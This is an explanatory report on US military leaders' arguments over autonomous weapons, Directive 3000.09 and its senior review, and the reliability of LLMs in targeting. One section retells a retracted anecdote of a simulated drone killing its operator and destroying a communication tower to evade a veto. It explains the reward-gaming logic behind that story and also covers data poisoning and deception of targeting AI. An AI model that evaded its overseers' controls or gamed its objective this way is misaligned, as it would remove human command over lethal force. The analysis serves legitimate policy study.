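# Military leaders' warnings about battlefield AI and autonomous weapons

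## What is an autonomous weapon, and how may officers speak about it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have used narrow versions since about 1980, mostly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since enabled weapons' software to recognise more kinds of objects, so commanders could leave more decisions to it.

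Senior officers disagree, often in public, about how much to leave to machines. Some warn against handing them decisions over the use of force, while others of the same rank think an enemy who automates first is the greater danger. The United States has the fullest public record of this argument, and much of it refers to Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Press accounts often misdescribe the directive, so its wording needs careful reading.

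### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe an attack as a loop: find a target, decide whether to strike it, strike, check the result, and start again. They then ask what role a human has in that loop.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Javelin, an American infantry missile, works this way. A soldier locks it onto a particular tank and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on American warships detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor watches. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene in time. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives into a radar that no one picked out beforehand.

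The directive sorts weapons into two categories, which don't exactly match the loop terms. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as the Javelin, attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if a supervisor can override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide for members of Congress, uses "autonomous" to mean "out of the loop" and contrasts it with supervised weapons, but the directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon under US policy, even when a sailor is watching it closely.

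Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on what counts as a group that an operator has selected. The glossary in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published text of the directive, allows a discrete group, such as one formation of tanks or one flotilla of ships, but not a general class or a specific model. If an operator picks out a column of tanks on a road and launches a missile that will choose one tank from the column, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead launches the missile to look for any tank of a given model, the weapon is autonomous, even though the hardware could be identical.

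Decision-support systems, which fall into neither category, are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the order to attack to a human. The best-known American example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which searches surveillance imagery and other intelligence for possible targets but does not fire weapons.

### What the directive covers and what it demands

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a revision that took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with new ethical principles and a full-page flowchart, and that it still did not ban any autonomous weapon. The directive only sets a procedure, and the Congressional Research Service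 also disputes news reports of a US ban.

The directive applies from design through testing to use in combat, and covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which can put targeting software outside its scope.

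The rules chiefly require that weapons be designed to leave the people who command and operate them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. They do not require a human in the loop. A 2018 US government white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no single level of judgment suits every context. The level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of one weapon. Human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. On that reading, a commander who sends a weapon into a stretch of sea for two hours to hunt enemy warships has exercised judgment, even though nobody approves the particular ship it hits.

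This may make the standard sound empty, which would be unfair. The directive attaches some fairly concrete duties to it:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator.
- Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and how to switch functions on and off.
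- Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts.
- Lawyers must review it, and the services must train the people who will use it.

The directive has a section on testing, which requires developers to show that a system's AI is robust and that they can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, therefore overstates the gap when it describes the directive as lacking specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does not, however, give a maximum error rate, and it leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. It does not require the lowest possible risk, which one could reach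 by never attacking anything.

### Senior review

For certain weapons, top officials have to make that decision in person. The directive calls this senior review. By default every autonomous weapon needs it, including one that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. There are four exemptions:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire at materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
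3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, of which electronic jamming would be an example.

The Javelin falls under the first exemption and a Phalanx on a crewed destroyer under the second. If the Pentagon wanted something like the Harpy, it would have to go through review. So would a sentry gun that picks out human beings, even with a soldier supervising it, because people are not materiel. (The Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons too. The text exempts them.)

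An exempt weapon must still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The directive also calls for a written record of why the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. This matters because the service that wants the weapon will usually be the one arguing that it is exempt.

A weapon that does need review goes through it twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

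In the first round, officials check that the design can allow appropriate human judgment and that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that plans for testing exist and that a preliminary legal review has taken place. In the second round, they must verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that its makers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour, that operators have adequate training, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or its data. A working group of officials and Joint Staff officers supports the review and can advise a service on whether its weapon needs one.

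A later version must go through the approval process again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved.

The vice chairman is the only uniformed officer among the signatories. Since the directive requires all three approvals at each stage, a serving officer can in principle stop an autonomous weapon rather than only advise against it.

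The directive requires a senior review in principle, but in cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The deputy secretary may waive only the senior review and its requirements, so the separate sections on testing and legal review still apply.

Congress has since added reporting duties. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists a provision with the same requirement and a 30-day deadline. The notice must include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, with a classified annex if necessary. An earlier act requires yearly reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval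 and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public learns much less about the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) recounted that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. When campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon was still not discussing the matter nine months later. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review is strict, lenient or mostly unused. If an officer praises or criticises it from experience, almost nobody can check what they say.

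### The overdue revision and the argument over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about speeding up the use of AI.

The deadline fell on 3 September. On 16 September Defense News still treated the 2023 text as the rule in force, and no replacement has become public since. This is only weak evidence that the text still stands, because the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it and could do the same with a directive. The law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public. The directive's current status is therefore unconfirmed.

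The memorandum gives few clues about what a new text would contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and neither keeps nor drops the phrase about appropriate human judgment. It does require AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition.

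The order set off an argument about what the directive should count as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes the largest change. It would treat the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, so the definition would cover the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the term has no settled meaning, but favours updating the existing definitions over rewriting them.

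The wider definition would perhaps change less than it seems. The directive's current text already lists finding, tracking and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, provided that an operator decides which targets to attack. If Maven were classed as a weapon and a human still chose every target, it would presumably count as semi-autonomous and so be exempt from senior review. The directive's rules on testing and clear controls would apply to it, which is a real gain. It would need the three signatures only if the software itself selected the targets and launched the attack.

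Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that the debate should not focus solely on how autonomous a system is. Defense News reported that he wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said at the same hearing that a person who presses "approve" may lack the time or the information to refuse. If they are right, a system can formally keep a human in the loop but give that person very little control, and the directive's categories would not reflect this.

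The new targeting doctrine makes this less hypothetical. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says that humans currently start each action, and it foresees systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. It adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Taken at face value, that statement describes practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop.

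### How officers may speak

An American officer who thinks these rules are too loose or too tight can say so in several ways, which differ in how candid the officer can be and how much the public hears.

By law and custom, officers speak first through private military advice, the professional opinion that senior officers owe civilian leaders, normally before a decision. Federal law makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary of defense, and lets the other chiefs submit their own view when they disagree with the chairman's. By custom, the adviser then carries out the decision and does not campaign against it. Officers are probably frankest in private advice, but it also leaves the least public evidence, apart from leaks and memoirs.

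Testimony to Congress is the main exception to that privacy. When the Senate Armed Services Committee considers an officer for a senior post, it asks the nominee to promise to give personal views on request, even if they differ from the administration's. The administration clears written statements beforehand, so officers' own views tend to come out in their answers to questions. In February 2003 a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, then head of the Army, how many troops an occupation of Iraq would need. Shinseki estimated several hundred thousand, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders publicly contradicted him within days. The rules allow officers to answer frankly, but they may still face consequences for doing so.

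Officers also write for professional journals, such as the Army's *Military Review* or the independent *Proceedings* of the US Naval Institute, and speak at conferences. Pentagon rules call for a security and policy review of much of this work, and authors usually add that the views are their own. Remarks in these settings tend to be general. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the serving head of US Special Operations Command, telling a conference in Tampa that troops must be "very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He does not criticise any official or weapon in the quoted remarks.

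A complaint to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, suits a narrower kind of objection. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals against service members who tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about violations of law or regulation, gross mismanagement or dangers to public safety. An officer who knew that a unit had fielded an autonomous weapon without the required approvals would have a strong complaint, but merely thinking an approval unwise would give the officer very little to report.

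An officer can also ask to resign or retire, though the service may delay or refuse the request. Generals who leave in protest seldom say so at the time, and people have long disagreed about whether they should. A public resignation informs voters, but it also gives the next president a reason to choose generals for their loyalty.

The law restricts serving officers' speech more than civilians'. Article 88 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, makes it an offence for a commissioned officer to use contemptuous words against the president, Congress, the secretary of defense and certain other officials. Prosecutions are very rare. In the best-known case, a court-martial convicted Henry Howe, a second lieutenant who carried a sign insulting President Johnson at a 1965 protest while off duty and in civilian clothes. Other articles punish disobedience and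 conduct unbecoming an officer, and in *Parker v. Levy* (1974) the Supreme Court accepted that the armed forces may restrict speech that the Constitution would protect in a civilian. None of these rules bans an officer from arguing that a weapon is unreliable. The risk to an officer's career is probably a stronger restraint, because a superior can end an officer's prospects without bringing charges.

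Retirement loosens these limits but does not remove them all. Regular officers who draw retired pay remain subject to the military code and therefore, at least formally, to Article 88. Their duty to protect classified information lasts for life. Retired generals and admirals may not lobby the Pentagon for one or two years, depending on rank, and need official approval to work for a foreign government. But they may write articles, sign open letters, testify as private citizens and criticise weapons policy as sharply as they like.

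Serving officers have the best access to current systems but are the least free to talk about them. Their public support for the administration's policy is weak evidence of their private opinion, because the job calls for it. Public doubt is stronger evidence, because expressing it carries a risk. Retired officers can speak freely, but their knowledge becomes outdated, and some now work for defence or technology firms. A former general on the board of a drone maker has a financial reason to call delay dangerous, and one who advises an AI company may have a reason to defend the limits it places on its products. These interests don't make either of them wrong, and both may have held the same views while serving, but readers should know who pays the speaker wherever the record shows it.

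## What do senior officers warn about?

Some officers who warn about autonomous weapons think a machine should never decide to kill a person, however good it becomes. Others think today's machines are not good enough, an objection that goes away when the technology improves. An officer can hold both views. The officers' arguments concern moral responsibility, the position of commanders, reliability, escalation and deception.

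### Killing must rest on a responsible human

General Paul Selva of the Air Force gave the best-known version of the moral argument on 18 July 2017, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on his nomination for a second term as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Senior review now requires the vice chairman's signature. The official transcript, *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017), records the whole exchange.

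Senator Gary Peters of Michigan first asked how far the services had got with robotics and autonomy. Selva replied that all of them were working out where AI might fit into their operations. He would not go into detail in public, because that could expose weaknesses the Pentagon believed its opponents had. But he called the technology "very compelling", particularly for interactions between machines in space and cyberspace, where speed matters most.

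Peters then raised Directive 3000.09, which he thought would expire that year, though it stayed in force until its 2023 revision. He said the Pentagon did not allow any machine to take lethal action without a human operator in the loop. He added that adversaries often ignored such ethical questions, and cited a *Defense One* article about Russian plans for weapons whose neural networks would identify and attack targets. He asked Selva how the renewal was going and what he thought of the Russian work.

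Selva predicted "a raucous debate" in the Pentagon about taking humans out of the decision to use lethal force. He said he wanted to keep the restriction against doing so because Americans take their values to war and the laws of war require force to be proportional and discriminate. He therefore did not think it "reasonable for us to put robots in charge" of whether to take a human life. He added that the United States still had to address the technology's development, find its vulnerabilities and exploit them to defend itself. He also warned against unleashing "a set of robots that we do not know how to control", a danger he considered "way off in the future" but wanted to deal with immediately.

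Peters had overstated the policy, which does not require a human in the loop, and Selva did not correct him, so the restriction Selva defended was stricter than the written rule. Selva supported other military uses of AI. Elsewhere in the hearing, he called defending computer networks at machine speed "an absolute requirement" and urged the Pentagon to adopt new software faster, including software that recognises targets automatically. Scharre (2017) noted in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons* that Selva had spoken a year earlier about technologies that "absolve humans" of deciding.

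Selva's appeal to values seems to rest on an unstated argument. Killing someone in war is justified only if somebody has weighed the reasons and can answer for the choice. A machine cannot weigh reasons in that sense, and nobody can meaningfully punish it, so it must not make the choice.

The best argument against requiring a human to make lethal decisions starts from how badly people make them. An essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that soldiers are sometimes tired, scared or angry and still bear moral responsibility for their lethal decisions. Its author asks how AI might support soldiers when the strain is greatest, and does not propose replacing them. But the same weaknesses could also be a reason to let a machine decide. If it could tell civilians from fighters more reliably than a frightened twenty-year-old, requiring the twenty-year-old to decide would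 lead to more civilian deaths.

Whether greater accuracy would justify letting a machine kill depends on what makes a killing wrong. Someone who counts only the people wrongly killed would let the more accurate shooter fire, but accuracy won't persuade someone who thinks the victim is owed a human decision. Selva's legal argument is more vulnerable to the accuracy argument than his appeal to values is, because distinguishing civilians from fighters is partly a skill, and machines may acquire it. Proportionality is harder to delegate to a machine because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and there is no agreed scale for that.

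Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, gave a different answer in August 2016, which Scharre (2018) set beside Selva's testimony. Kendall said that others would build such weapons without the same constraints, and that the United States would be at "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. His claim is about the military consequences of restraint, so it could be true even if Selva is right about the morality.

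### Commanders answer for weapons they cannot predict

Armed forces hold commanders responsible for what their people and weapons do. This seems fair when a commander could have foreseen and prevented the result. But software that has learned from examples can behave in ways that neither its operators nor its designers expected. If a weapon running such software kills the wrong people, investigators must either blame a commander who could not have foreseen it or blame no one.

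At the Tampa conference on 19 May 2026, the moderator asked Admiral Bradley of US Special Operations Command about using AI to find targets. Bradley replied, according to Task & Purpose, that whoever threw the first stone from the first sling had to have confidence that it would hit the intended target. He can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, according to WTOP News' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), but humans would first need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

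Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) fairly described the speech as a call for a "reality check", but Bradley does support the technology, conditionally. A month earlier he had told lawmakers that special operations forces were adding AI and autonomy "at every level", according to Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026). He called them critical for sensing the battlefield and for being able to "project violence".

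Bradley also said in Tampa that there will "always be a human in the loop" when his forces deliver violence, which is hard to reconcile with the other remarks. If AI determines the targets, he presumably means that a person will still approve each attack, but it is unclear how much that person could check.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, responds to the worry about commanders. Long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles each put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. The chapter argues that AI speeds up this trend without fundamentally altering the moral structure that governs it. On this view, an officer who orders an attack would answer for it whatever the weapon, and one who does not trust the weapon should not use it.

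Commanders already answer for things they cannot predict exactly, such as where a given shell will land. But test firings show how widely shells scatter, and gunners can correct for wind and temperature. The measured error rate of image-recognition software, however, applies only to scenes like those in its tests, and smoke, snow or a new coat of paint can raise it by an unknown amount. Every drone in a batch may also run the same software, so all of them can make the same mistake on the same day. The reply is therefore convincing for weapons whose errors testers have measured in similar conditions, but for other weapons it leaves a commander responsible for a risk of unknown size.

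### The technology is too unreliable

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, made a much narrower claim on 26 February 2026, writing on LinkedIn about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Claude is a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text. "No LLM, anywhere, in its current form", Shanahan wrote, should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". Marcus reprinted the comments with Shanahan's permission in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

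The blog newscontroller (2026) has a longer text of the post in *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*. Shanahan thought that Directive 3000.09 would, at least in theory, not allow such a weapon without sufficient human oversight. He also warned, beyond weapons, that the most advanced models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" and that over-reliance on them was "a recipe for catastrophe". He wanted government, industry and universities to work out rules that would make the use of every company's models secure, reliable and predictable.

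People listened to Shanahan because of his career. He served for 36 years and led Project Maven, which brought AI to the analysis of drone footage and later grew into the Maven Smart System. He then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. That same year, he faced protests by Google employees against Maven. He wrote that it would be "reasonable to assume I would take the Pentagon's side" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*).

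He retired in 2020, though, before LLMs came into wide use, so his post is not a firsthand account of how the Pentagon uses them. He now consults on AI for national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, gives more of the technical reasoning than Shanahan's post, which mainly gives a verdict. In December 2025 she published a conference paper arguing that government agencies should prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), she argued for the ban because LLMs make too many mistakes, not because she feared they would be clever enough to go rogue.

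The mistakes come from how LLMs produce text, one fragment at a time, by estimating which fragment is likely to come next. Likely text is often true, but when the model lacks a fact it may write something fluent but false, called a hallucination. A chatbot user can check the answer, but when a weapon needs no human approval to fire, a false report of a missile launcher with no civilians nearby leads directly to an attack.

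Designers cannot rely on telling the weapon to hold fire when it is unsure, because a model's stated confidence is an imperfect guide to whether it is right. Small changes in the wording of an instruction can also change the model's answer, so it is hard to know how far a successful test applies to the next case.

Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, takes this reasoning further. She argues that if models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision-support systems, because often the only difference is a human who tends to accept the machine's advice. Her argument is strongest when that person has seconds to decide and no other source of information. An analyst with an hour and a second satellite image is a real safeguard. Experiments on soldiers can show how often people in either position catch the machine's errors.

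The Pentagon hardly contested Shanahan's central claim. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as O'Brien reported. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more substantial reply. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. An error rate that would be intolerable in a city might be acceptable against uncrewed boats in open water.

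Michael's approach makes sense for weapons whose error rates have been measured, but not for an LLM whose error rate nobody knows. Shanahan's statement does not apply to the many weapons that need no LLM, such as the Harpy. And because he was referring to an LLM "in its current form", the question has to be considered again for each new generation of models.

### The drone that attacked its operator

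The most widely repeated story about AI's unreliability is not evidence of it. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023. According to PolitiFact, he described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. In his account, the drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred result, and it attacked the operator when the operator refused permission.

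In Hamilton's story, the trainers then taught the drone not to kill the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to hold it back, as Aviacionline recounts.

Press reports spread the story on 1 June. On 2 June, the society posted a notice that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place. "We've never run that experiment", Hamilton said in a statement printed by Gizmodo Australia, but he added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

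The reasoning holds up, within limits. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids strikes on three of ten sites. A drone that obeys scores 70, while one that kills the operator and destroys all ten sites scores 100. If the designers subtract 1,000 points for killing the operator, that option scores −900, but knocking out the radio tower still leads to 100. The designers have penalised one way of evading the order, but the drone still gains by evading it. AI researchers have found many harmless versions of this in games and simulations, where programs collect points in ways their designers never intended.

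The story also assumes that the drone can fire without receiving an instruction, since otherwise destroying the tower would not help it. Hamilton's drone therefore behaves like one with a human on the loop, whose silence counts as permission, even though he described a human who gave the final instruction. If a separate lock kept the weapon safe until an authenticated "yes" arrived, cutting the link would leave the drone unable to fire. A designer can therefore remove the advantage of destroying the tower without solving the deeper problem of what the drone is trying to maximise, provided that the software cannot tamper with the lock.

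### Machines acting at speed could escalate a conflict

Two armed forces that automate their responses could be exchanging fire before any leader understands why. One side's sensors might mistake an exercise for an attack and trigger an automated response, which the other side's software would then treat as an attack. People might notice the mistake if they had time, but each side automates its responses to save time.

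The standard example is a Soviet false alarm, retold in Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* On 26 September 1983, an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, broke protocol and refused to report the strike as confirmed because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had misread sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov said decades later that nobody would have questioned him if he had passed the warning on.

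Petrov drew on his own view of how a nuclear war would begin, which the sensors could not supply, and he had time to use it. Some American officers raise the same worry about nuclear command today, but it also applies to conventional weapons. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

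Supporters of automation reply that a slow human can be the greater danger. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon's technology chief had tested Anthropic's limits by posing a case in which a nuclear missile was heading for the United States, with minutes or seconds left to decide. Selva had partly agreed with this argument in 2017, when he told the senators that an armed force that could not defend its networks at machine speed would give its opponents room to defeat it.

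In his testimony, he wanted machine speed for defending networks but a human decision for killing, which suggests a sensible place to draw the line. By the same logic, software might shoot at an incoming missile, while people decide whether to strike back at whoever launched it. Firing an interceptor at a false alarm usually wastes ammunition, but retaliating for one could start a war. Interceptors can still kill the wrong people, as they did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen.

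### An enemy could deceive or hack the system

Weapons have to work against people who are trying to defeat them. An enemy can paint vehicles differently, build decoys, broadcast false signals, plant misleading examples in the data software learns from, or break into the network. Human lookouts may not all fall for the same trick, but a trick that fools a piece of software should work on every weapon that runs it until someone notices and changes the code.

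In the same London talk, Hamilton cautioned against relying too much on AI because it is so easy to deceive, but the drone story overshadowed this warning. Three years later, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reported a similar warning from an American special operations leader, who connected deception with escalation. Commanders who cannot tell real information from fabrications may attack over something that never happened, even if their own weapons use no AI.

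Selva's testimony supports the argument because he wanted the United States to find and exploit weaknesses in such technology. If American officers expect to fool Russian autonomous weapons, they should expect Russian officers to try to fool American ones.

But enemies can attack human control as well. A person who approves each strike remotely needs a radio link, which jamming can break. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. People are also easy to fool. North Korea's forces were deceiving human analysts when Selva called them "very good at camouflage, concealment, and deception" in the 2017 hearing.

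A drone with no autonomy will usually miss, crash or return to base if it loses its operator, but one whose software has been fooled may hit a bus. An army that is losing may accept that risk near the front line, where few civilians remain, and still have good reason to refuse it over a town.

### "Never" and "not yet"

To separate moral objections from technical ones, we can ask whether an officer would accept an autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes than good soldiers in every realistic trial. An officer who would still refuse believes that machines should never decide to kill, an objection that better technology would not resolve. If the officer would accept the weapon, the objection is that the technology isn't ready yet, which tests can support or refute. Nobody seems to have asked these officers the question in this form, so the table gives the closest interpretation of what each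 one said.

| Officer | Post when speaking | Date | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen. Paul Selva | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | July 2017 | "Never" where he appeals to values, "not yet" where he fears losing control |
| Col. Tucker Hamilton | Air Force chief of AI test and operations | May 2023 | "Not yet" |
| Gen. Mark Milley | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then retired | 2023–2024 | Expects the weapons and wants the country ready |
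| Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan | Retired | February 2026 | "Not yet", for LLMs |
| Adm. Frank Bradley | Head of US Special Operations Command | May 2026 | "Not yet" for AI that determines targets, with a human "always" in the loop |
| Adm. Brad Cooper | Head of US Central Command | 2026 | Humans "always" decide |

Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, used the strongest words of any serving officer here. Arab News quotes him as saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He offered this as reassurance while praising AI tools for cutting work that took hours or days down to seconds. "Always" could state a principle or only describe current practice, and neither Cooper nor Bradley gave a moral reason for leaving the decision to humans. Bradley's reason was the need for confidence in where the violence will land, which better technology could satisfy.

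Milley's position is the hardest to classify. As chairman, he told NPR in June 2023 that American policy, unlike that of some "adversarial countries", was to keep humans in the decision-making loop (Michigan Public, 2023). Like Peters, he described the policy as stricter than its text. That October, days after retiring, he urged the country in a *60 Minutes* interview to "be prepared" for AI in war, according to Geo News' *TERMINATOR?* (2023).

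Army Times (2024) reported that by July 2024 he was guessing that robots would make up a quarter to a third of the US military within 10 to 15 years, and that AI systems could command them. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay the next month, he and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for an overhaul of the armed forces and the ethical use of robots and AI. They wrote that Washington would not get it exactly right, but "it must get it less wrong than its enemies" (quoted on the blog mesazona, 2024). Schmidt founded a company that makes military drones, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

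Milley warned the country about what was coming, and headlines that presented him as an opponent of military AI misread him. He never argued in these statements that a machine must not decide to kill. He feared falling behind, which puts him close to the officers who think delay is the greater danger.

Most of these officers are saying "not yet", which raises the question of how much testing would be enough. If a weapon attacks wrongly with probability *p* in each trial, it passes *n* independent trials without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect record over *n* trials therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that *p* is below about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a mistake, the error rate could still be nearly 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

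Those figures are useful only to the extent that the trials resemble the war. They become less relevant if the enemy changes tactics, and a software update may require new trials. The directive also sets no acceptable error rate, so someone must choose one. Two officers can agree on every figure in a test report and still disagree about whether the weapon is reliable enough to use.

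## Why do other senior officers call delay the greater danger?

Testing a weapon thousands of times can take years, and an enemy can use those years too. Officers who press for speed argue that American troops will face autonomous weapons whether or not the United States fields its own, and that an army that adapts late will lose lives as a result. They don't usually claim that the machines are already reliable enough.

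### Caine: act first

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this case on 16 September 2026 at the annual conference of the Air & Space Forces Association. He said US forces must assume that "our formations will be hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). In a future fight, he said, the side that can see, understand, decide and act first would have the advantage.

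For about 25 years, American forces mostly fought insurgents who could not seriously threaten their aircraft, radio links or supply lines. Caine said American forces no longer have those advantages, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He pointed to Ukraine, where some drones use computer vision to keep flying toward a target after jamming cuts their link to the pilot. In some places, he said, a new Russian recruit survives as little as 20 to 30 minutes at the front. He gave no source for that figure in the reported remarks. He urged industry to deliver weapons faster and more cheaply because "we cannot buy time".

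*US military must adapt as formations will be 'hunted' by autonomous systems* (Stassis, 2026) also paraphrases him as saying that autonomy will not matter without trusted leaders. In the reported remarks, he does not ask for machines to take over the decision to kill. A commander can also "decide first" by getting good intelligence sooner. Caine's main American success story involved no weapon. In June, an uncrewed boat picked up the two crew members of an Apache helicopter that had crashed near Oman.

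Admiral Bradley, who urged care with AI in lethal decisions, could probably agree with most of this speech, because Caine mainly wants the armed forces to buy and learn faster. Letting machines attack without human approval needs further justification, and a retired general has offered some.

### Petraeus: what he predicts and what he recommends

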